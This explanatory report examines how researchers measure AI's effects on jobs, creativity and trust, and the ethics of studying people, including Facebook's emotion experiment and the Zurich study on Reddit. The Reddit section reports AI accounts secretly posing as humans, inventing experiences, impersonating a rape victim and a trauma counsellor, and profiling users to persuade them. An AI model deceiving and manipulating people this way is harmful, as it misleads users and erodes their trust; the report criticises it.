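Researchers can rarely decide who gets AI, so they look for events that change access for whole groups. Chen and Stratton's staggered difference-in-differences study relied on the assumption that early and late adopters would have followed parallel paths without AI. The method also requires that there is no interference, meaning that early adopters don't affect the firms still waiting. If one firm adopts AI and takes 10 contracts from a rival that hasn't, the total number of contracts stays the same, but the estimated effect is 20 because the first firm gained 10 and the second lost 10.

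The choice of comparison firms also matters. If AI adds another 5 units to a firm's output each year after adoption, a firm that adopts in its rival's second year of use will gain 5 units that year, and so will the rival. A researcher who uses the rival as the comparison will conclude that AI has no effect. Newer versions of the method avoid this by comparing adopters only with firms that haven't yet adopted.

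A *natural experiment* uses a change that happened for reasons unrelated to the outcome. ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy at the end of March 2023, after the data protection authority intervened, and returned about four weeks later. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. This is evidence that the ban caused the drop if nothing else disrupted Italian programmers in those two days, which is plausible. But many Italians soon got around the ban with tools that disguise a user's location. The study therefore measures the effect of a sudden interruption, and provides little evidence about how Italy would fare without chatbots.

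Outages are shorter still, but there are more of them. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that trading in American shares fell while ChatGPT was down. They had to assume that outages don't tend to happen when trading would have been unusual anyway. This could fail if heavy demand on busy news days brings the service down, although such days would normally have more trading. Outages also affect people less when they can switch to another company's chatbot, and studying outages can't reveal effects that take months to develop.

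Parikh and colleagues suggest making the same use of changes in a platform's safety filters and differences between national laws. Changes in filters are more promising, since countries with different AI laws also differ in many other ways.

### Have young workers lost jobs to AI?

Effects on employment are hard to measure with any of these methods, because the people who lose out may never have used AI. A graduate who can't find a job doesn't appear in a trial or a chatbot's usage records. Researchers instead rate how well AI could do the tasks in each occupation, then compare employment in occupations with higher and lower ratings.

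*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford University, did this for the United States using records from the payroll company ADP. The main French study is *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, which the central bank, the Banque de France, published in October 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* describes the French study's methods.

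| | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, to June 2026 | Official records of hires and contract endings, January 2019 to March 2026, and a survey of firms' AI use |
| Age group | 22 to 25 | 21 to 29 |
| Exposure measure | GPT-4's ratings of each occupation's tasks | A language model's ratings, allowing for expertise, physical presence and human contact |
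| Comparison | Less exposed occupations, and older workers | Least exposed occupations, older workers, and firms that use AI less |
| Outcome since November 2022 | Number of people employed | Number of permanent hires |
| Change in more exposed occupations | −11% | −28.3% |
| Change in less exposed occupations | +10% | −7.5% |

The American headline figure comes from dividing 0.89 by 1.10, which gives 0.81. Employment of young people in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The same calculation for France gives a shortfall of about 22% in hires rather than employment.

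The distinction matters because French workers also left their jobs less often. Endings of permanent contracts among people in their twenties fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Suppose an employer has 100 young staff and normally hires 30 and loses 30 each year. If hires fall by 28.3% and departures by 23%, about 21.5 people join and 23.1 leave, a net loss of fewer than 2 people a year, compared with 8.5 if departures hadn't changed. The fall in departures could also have reduced hiring, since an employer who loses fewer people has fewer vacancies to fill.

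Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. This doesn't contradict the American result, because people aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP sample, and even a large fall in their employment hardly changes the total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no sign of widespread job losses. The French age group is also wider than the American one. The gap is much smaller from age 26 in the American data, and Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the French gap also shrinks with age.

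Statistics Canada published its first results in January, in *Tendances de l'emploi au Canada à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026). By November it had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in occupations with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring fell in the least exposed French occupations too. A decline across all occupations points to a weak labour market, so only the additional decline in exposed occupations can be evidence about AI. That additional decline was large in France, and the Canadian findings suggest that it was small or absent in Canada.

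Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by adjusting for them. Their estimates compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with workers of the same age in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
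| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points, not statistically significant |

Rising interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education could explain half of it. The figure adjusted for education is better if graduates had problems unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But if a high share of graduates mainly indicates that an occupation relies on textbook knowledge that AI can replace, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. The data can't show which explanation is right, because none of the least exposed occupations has more than 35% graduates.

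Researchers still disagree about how much remote work explains falling employment in occupations exposed to AI. Goldschlag cites it as one reason why the fall doesn't prove that AI is the cause. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to the payroll data and still found a link, which suggests that the disagreement comes from the difference in data. Remote work and exposure to AI may also be hard to separate in France. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that the more a job can be done from home, the easier it is to automate.

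The parallel-paths assumption also fails, at least for the pandemic years. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 of those 30 points reversed the earlier rise, returning relative employment to its pre-pandemic level by November 2022. A simple return to normal should have stopped there, but relative employment kept falling for more than three years, which is some of the best evidence that something new was happening.

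Some evidence points more specifically to AI. Employment of young people fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, and not in those where they mostly work on tasks with it. Explanations based on interest rates or remote work don't predict that pattern. But the usage figures date from 2025 and later, so the causation could run the other way. Programmers, for example, might delegate more to Claude because they have fewer junior colleagues. The French statistics office, INSEE (2026), notes that employment in computer programming has declined in France and the United States while the value the industry adds has risen. A slump in demand for software would normally have reduced both.

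The ADP figures probably overstate the gap for the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 the most exposed fifth fell behind by 13.2 points in the ADP data but by only 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey (confidence interval −5.5 to +1.1). The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and disagree mostly on education, health and public administration. The ADP sample also follows the same firms and includes few very small ones. If a young programmer joined a start-up instead of a bank, the data would show a lost job at the bank but not the new job at the start-up.

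Interference is a further problem, and adjusting for the characteristics of occupations can't remove it. Suppose there are 100 young people in exposed occupations and 100 in other occupations. AI eliminates 10 of the exposed jobs, and all 10 people find work in the other group. The counts become 90 and 110, which the method measures as a shortfall of 18%, although everyone has a job. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the real changes (−11% and +10%). Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between more and less exposed occupations, but new graduates may be starting out in different ones.

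The 1.9% figure also doesn't measure AI's total effect, since employment grew in every older age group and nobody knows how much young people's employment would have grown without AI. Comparisons between occupations show which groups have done worse than others, but not how many jobs AI has created or destroyed overall. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, likewise concludes that existing studies can't determine the total effect. The figures make it likely that AI has contributed to weaker hiring of young people in some office jobs, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with this.

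### Effects that no individual shows

Some effects, such as essays becoming more alike, exist only in groups. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked people to write very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories with AI ideas to be more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another. Every writer could be right to accept the help, even if readers as a whole end up with less variety.

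Researchers measure this kind of uniformity by comparing pairs of texts. Suppose people writing without AI choose evenly among 50 themes, so that two writers have a 2% chance of picking the same one. A chatbot suggests only five of those themes, so two AI users have a 20% chance. An AI user and a non-user still match 2% of the time. If a share p of writers use AI, both writers in a pair are users with probability p², and the chance that a random pair matches is:

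2% + 18% × p²

The chance is 2.7% when 20% of writers use AI and 13.5% when 80% do. Quadrupling the share of users makes the increase caused by AI 16 times as large, so a study in the early years of a technology can easily miss the effect. An ordinary randomised trial can measure it if the researchers compare pairs within each group as well as individual scores. A short trial can't capture later feedback, such as non-users starting to imitate the style they keep reading.

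Trust in information is harder to study because people can lose it just by hearing that fakes exist. In a 2025 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Lai, Nimmo and colleagues reviewed 86 papers and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. The fear that generative AI would undermine democratic decisions appeared in just over a third of them. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and all nine were one-off laboratory studies on limited topics. They tested, for instance, whether people could tell AI-generated content from human work, or whether seeing AI-generated content affected their memory. None could show what happens to a society where such content is everywhere.

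Lai and colleagues stress that researchers need a baseline from before generative AI. Records of online fraud go back far enough to provide one. Lai and colleagues also examine the fear that fabricated academic articles will erode trust in knowledge. They find that researchers would need to know both the rate at which journals rejected or retracted unreliable articles before generative AI and what the public thought of scientific articles at the time. The journals' records may still exist, but researchers can't now collect answers to questions that no survey asked before 2022.

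Researchers can measure change more easily in places that keep good records. A hospital can record when a doctor used AI and what happened to the patient, and a court could require lawyers to declare their use of AI. AI's effect on an election is harder to measure because too many other things influence the result, and much of the AI content that voters see is hard to identify.

Even a clear fall in trust isn't necessarily harmful. Suppose people believe 80% of genuine news photographs and 40% of fakes, and a few years later they believe 70% and 30%. If one photograph in ten is fake, the share that people judge correctly falls from 78% to 70%. If half are fake, it stays at 70%. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by asking people only how much they trust photographs. They also need to test people on real and fake examples and estimate how common fakes are.

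## Consent and protection for the people studied

To test whether people can tell real news photographs from fakes, researchers have to show them some fakes. Few people would mind this if they were told afterwards. But some studies of AI use people's private chats, or have them argue with an AI that is presented as a person. A university ethics board usually has to approve such a study first, but at an AI company there may be no outside check.

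### What an ethics board checks

American universities follow a set of federal regulations known as the Common Rule, which they apply through *institutional review boards*. Each board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) lists what a board must establish before it approves a study. The main requirements are:

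- The risks are as low as a sound design allows, and reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance of the knowledge.
- The selection of participants is fair, so researchers don't pick people because they are easy to pressure.
- Participants give *informed consent*. Researchers tell them the purpose, length, procedures and foreseeable risks, starting with whatever is most likely to affect their decision.
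- Participants know they can withdraw at any time without penalty.
- The researchers protect participants' privacy.

A study has *minimal risk* if the harm or discomfort it might cause is no more likely or severe than what people face in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. A board can waive consent for such a study only if the study would be impracticable without the waiver and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers must also tell participants about the study afterwards when appropriate. Many surveys of adults are exempt from most of the rules, for example if the researchers don't record who gave which answers.

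### Whom the rules bind

The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A living person is a *human subject* if researchers study them by interacting with them or changing their surroundings, or if researchers use their identifiable private information.

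Suppose a company gives half a million users a more affectionate chatbot for a month to see whether they talk to it longer. If the company uses its own money and wants only to improve its product, the Common Rule doesn't apply. If a professor with a federal grant ran the same test to study loneliness, a review board would have to review it and the professor would need consent or a waiver, even though the users' experience would be identical. Other rules fill part of this gap. Many universities review all their research on people, some journals require authors to follow the Common Rule, and Maryland extends the federal requirements to privately funded research.

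European law covers far more organisations, but it regulates how they use data rather than what they do to people.

| | US Common Rule | EU General Data Protection Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Institutions doing research that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate | Almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU |
| What they need | A board's approval, and consent unless the board waives it | A legal basis, of which consent is only one |
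| Data on health or political opinions | No special category | Prohibited by default, with exceptions that include explicit consent and some research |
| What it leaves out | Most experiments that companies pay for themselves | Anonymous data, and any risks that don't come from the use of data |

The company would need a legal basis to analyse its European users' conversations, but the regulation would not require it to get an ethics board's approval for the affectionate chatbot.

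### Facebook's emotional-contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from users' news feeds to see whether moods spread online. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment, which involved 689,003 people who used the site in English. One group saw fewer posts with positive words, and another saw fewer with negative words. Each time a user opened the feed, each post of the relevant kind had a chance of being hidden, set for each user at between 10% and 90%. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Software counted the emotional words, so the researchers didn't read any posts.

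When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in what they wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. People wrote about 200 words each that week, so the drop in positive words amounts to roughly one word for every five people.

Kramer worked for Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University at the time. Cornell's board decided that it didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run it independently and Hancock had seen only the results. However, the paper credits all three researchers with designing the study, as The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) documents. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal *PNAS*, said the researchers had told her that Cornell had approved it as a "pre-existing dataset". The legal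 scholar Michelle Meyer agreed that federal policy did not require Cornell to review the study, according to VentureBeat's *Cornell University*. That may be correct, but no outside board seems to have assessed the risks before the experiment began.

*Bit by Bit* identifies two main objections to the Facebook emotion experiment: the lack of consent beyond Facebook's terms of service and the lack of meaningful outside review. The paper reporting the experiment treated users' acceptance of the data policy as informed consent, but Facebook didn't add research to that policy until about four months after the experiment. The paper doesn't mention excluding users under 18. Good Authority's *Was the Facebook emotion experiment unethical?* argues that Facebook could have asked for volunteers with a clear opt-in message.

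Kramer replied that the change was very small and affected only about one user in 2,500 for a week. Facebook was also already filtering everyone's feed. Telling people the exact purpose might have changed what they wrote, but a more general request to join a study of news feeds would have reduced this problem.

In July 2014, *PNAS* published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* by its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, but did not retract the paper. Verma accepted that the Common Rule did not bind Facebook but warned that the company may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and opting out. That October, Facebook promised that a wider and more senior group of staff would review its research, with extra checks for studies of minors or sensitive topics. A commentary from the Petrie-Flom Center (2014) welcomed the company's commitment to keep publishing but said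 the new review process could not be judged from the announcement. Jackman (2016) later described the process in *Research review at Facebook*.

### The undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView. On this Reddit forum, which has almost 4 million members, people post an opinion, invite others to change their minds, and award a "delta" to any comment that succeeds. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, describes how they randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply.

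| What the AI used | Share of replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| The post alone | 17% |
| The post and a profile of its author | 18% |
| Training on past comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human comments, for comparison | 3% |

Another model built a profile of the author by inferring their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. This was probably the most intrusive part of the study, yet results with and without it differed by one point, which is well within what chance would produce.

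AI's advantage over people is also less certain than the table suggests. The researchers randomly assigned only the kind of AI reply, so the comparison with human comments was not randomised. They also discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. The AI accounts invented personal experiences as evidence, which an honest human commenter can't do. According to the moderators, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

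According to the draft, the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university told The Washington Post (2025) that the committee had reviewed a project that included four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports the university's statement that the committee had called this study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers did not follow it, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). They broke the forum's rules on AI-generated comments and never consulted its moderators. In one prompt, they falsely told the model that the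 users had given informed consent.

The researchers argued that people came to the forum to have their views challenged, that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. Their best argument is that the study was more realistic than earlier experiments, which mostly used paid participants who knew they were being studied. A propagandist would target unsuspecting people. If AI is several times as persuasive as people in real discussions, the public needs to know.

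In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst suggested conditions for studying people without their consent. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge gained should justify the study. Researchers should tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. They also need permission from whoever is responsible for the community, which in the Reddit case meant the moderators.

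The study lacked that permission, and Hurst thinks it probably could not be called low-risk because it involved posing as a trauma therapist. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them beforehand. They might still have refused this study, but the researchers could then have recruited volunteers for a separate forum and warned them that some accounts might be AI. The results would have been less realistic, but anyone who revealed a traumatic experience would have known that they might be telling a machine.

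The university at first defended the study's value and called the risks minimal, though it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers then decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The university promised stricter reviews and said its ethics committee would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. The data protection commissioner told SWI swissinfo.ch that she was concerned about the profiling of users.

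### A small risk and a billion users

Suppose a new chatbot personality causes serious harm, such as a mental breakdown, to one user in 100,000.

| People exposed | Expected cases of serious harm |
|---|---|
| 1,000 in a study | 0.01 |
| 310,000, about as many as in Facebook's two experimental groups | 3 |
| 1 billion users | 10,000 |

A board reviewing the study of 1,000 people would see a 1% chance that at least one participant is seriously harmed, and might reasonably call the risk minimal. It would not count the 10,000 cases after the launch, because under the Common Rule, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. No board would review the launch either, because it isn't research.

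The small study would almost certainly miss the harm. Researchers would need about 300,000 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. They would also have to distinguish harm caused by the chatbot from breakdowns that would have happened anyway. If one user in 10,000 would have a breakdown without the new personality, a trial would need about 16.5 million people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The new personality would seriously harm about 165 people in that trial.

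Nobody should plan a trial that would harm 165 people, but a company that skipped the trial and launched the new personality would harm about 10,000 and might never find out. A gradual launch, with close monitoring and a rule for when to stop, could harm far fewer people than either the trial or a full launch.

*Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us* makes the strongest case for letting companies experiment. Meyer and Chabris argue that outrage over company experiments rests on a moral illusion, in which people often accept an untested change for everyone but object when a company tries it on half its users first. The bioethicist Eric Meslin warned in Relias Media's *Special Report* that criticising Facebook could make companies more secretive about research they would do anyway.

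In *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn offer a different explanation of the outrage. They found that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst condition. On this view, people objected to Facebook's experiment because they thought it wrong to hide friends' good news, whether or not the company was running a test. This suggests that a company shouldn't test a version on some users if it would be wrong to give that version to everyone. The company could still compare two menu layouts, but it shouldn't test an AI that claims to be a trauma counsellor.

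Testing doesn't always benefit users. If a company learns that an affectionate chatbot keeps lonely people talking, it might use the result to sell more subscriptions. The argument for experiments is much stronger when the company measures harm as well as use and publishes what it finds.

### Private chats and the people mentioned in them

Most users accept a chatbot's terms of service without reading them, so their acceptance is weak evidence that they understand or want research on their conversations. Before Anthropic's interviewees agreed to take part, the company told them that it would use their answers for research and might publish them without identifying details. People whose ordinary chats contribute to usage statistics usually get no separate request for consent.

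Studying only people who give permission can make the statistics wrong. Suppose 1,500 of a million users show signs of suicidal thinking, a rate of 0.15%. If 10% of all users agree to research but only 5% of those at risk do, the measured rate is 0.075%, half the true figure. If researchers instead include everyone by default, and 5% of all users but 20% of those at risk opt out, the measured rate is about 0.126%. The opt-out system is more accurate here, but it includes people who never noticed they had a choice.

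People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and they can't meaningfully agree to uses they couldn't have foreseen. A reasonable compromise would be to give people a prominent way to opt out of statistics that can be produced without anyone reading their chats, and to require explicit consent before researchers read someone's conversations or link them to a survey. The Common Rule already allows *broad consent* for future research, which requires researchers to describe the kinds of studies, the information involved, who might use it and for how long.

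None of this protects other people users mention. If a woman tells a chatbot that her brother, the only dentist in their village, is an alcoholic, removing his name won't hide who he is. He could count as a human subject under the Common Rule, and European law protects his data too. Yet researchers can't ask for his consent without revealing what his sister wrote. They have to protect him by removing such details and publishing only totals. Anthropic's published quotations mention interviewees' parents, children and friends, and its staff checked the quotations by hand for identifying details.

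AI also makes it harder to keep data anonymous. Rothschild and colleagues warn that AI could be used to infer sensitive facts that people never disclosed, or to identify them from supposedly anonymous records. They conclude that people in such records may still count as human subjects.

### Children and people in crisis

Research with children normally requires a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement. But a teenager who talks to a chatbot because of trouble at home may be unable to ask a parent. A study that includes only teenagers with permission would miss many of the people researchers most need to understand. An ethics board can waive parental permission when requiring it wouldn't protect the child, as in some research on abuse, but the board must substitute another safeguard.

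Excluding everyone at risk makes a trial safer, but researchers then can't say how the product affects those people. If they take part, both arms of the trial should have the same access to emergency help. In studies of past chats, separating the text from the user's account protects privacy but prevents a researcher who finds a suicide plan from contacting the person. The chatbot therefore has to offer help during the conversation.

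### Harm to people who never took part

The Zurich researchers replied to about 1,000 posts, but they may have damaged trust across the whole forum. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell asked whether people there would still believe they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Research can also harm a group by misrepresenting it, for example if an AI summary of interviews distorts what a minority thinks.

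A study can be unfair to other members of a group even if every participant consents. Consulting the group's representatives helps, but if they had a veto, a government could block a study of its own surveillance, or a company could block research on how its chatbot affects children. Researchers should need a stronger reason to override a volunteer moderator who is protecting a forum than to override an official who is protecting a reputation.

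Similar questions arise when researchers from rich countries work in poorer ones. Suppose a company tests an AI tutor in Kenyan schools because trials are cheaper there, then sells it at a price those schools can't afford. The pupils bear the risks of testing a product that benefits others. But if researchers avoided poorer countries, people there would have to rely on products nobody had tested in their schools or languages. Tahaei and colleagues recommend that researchers design surveys with the communities they study instead of treating people only as sources of data. For the tutor trial, a fair agreement could also include review by a Kenyan ethics board and affordable access if the product works.

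### What researchers owe a control group

A trial has to withhold AI from some people, or at least give them less of it. This is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the AI helps. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, the control group, which had no chatbot, did better at identifying what might be wrong than the people who had one.

Withholding an AI tool from a control group is harder to justify when there is already good evidence that the tool helps. Researchers can then compare the tool with the best existing help rather than with nothing, or give it to the control group when the trial ends. The second option is fair to participants, but it prevents researchers from measuring effects that take years to appear. Researchers should also decide in advance what results would make them stop the trial early. The Common Rule requires them, when appropriate, to tell participants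 about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue.

Some people already depend on AI for their work, as METR found when developers refused to work without it. For them, joining the control group means giving up a tool they already use. Researchers should tell them this before they agree to take part, and shouldn't pay so much that people who need the money feel unable to refuse.

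### Current guidance

In the chapter on human subjects in the 2026 report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild and colleagues recommend that researchers assess the risks of using AI before they collect data, and match the safeguards to those risks. The report's principles are voluntary and go beyond existing legal requirements. A sentence in the consent form may be enough if AI only transcribes interviews and a person checks the result. If AI conducts the interview or an outside company keeps the data, researchers should explain this in a separate section or ask for separate consent, and let people opt out where feasible.

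The chapter allows researchers to delay disclosure when it would invalidate a study, such as one testing whether people can recognise AI. The risks must be minimal, and researchers must not deceive anyone about material harms. They must also document their reasons and tell participants afterwards. The Reddit study would have had difficulty meeting these conditions.

Binding rules for companies remain limited. The Common Rule, which was still in force in June 2026 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2026), doesn't cover most experiments that companies pay for themselves. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires informed consent for certain real-world tests of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. That requirement usually wouldn't apply to a change in an ordinary chatbot's personality.

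Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich study unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but still argue for experiments that serve the public. Companies could apply the same standard without waiting for a new law by having an independent board review any test that deceives users or could affect their health. Tests of menu layouts could go ahead as they do now.
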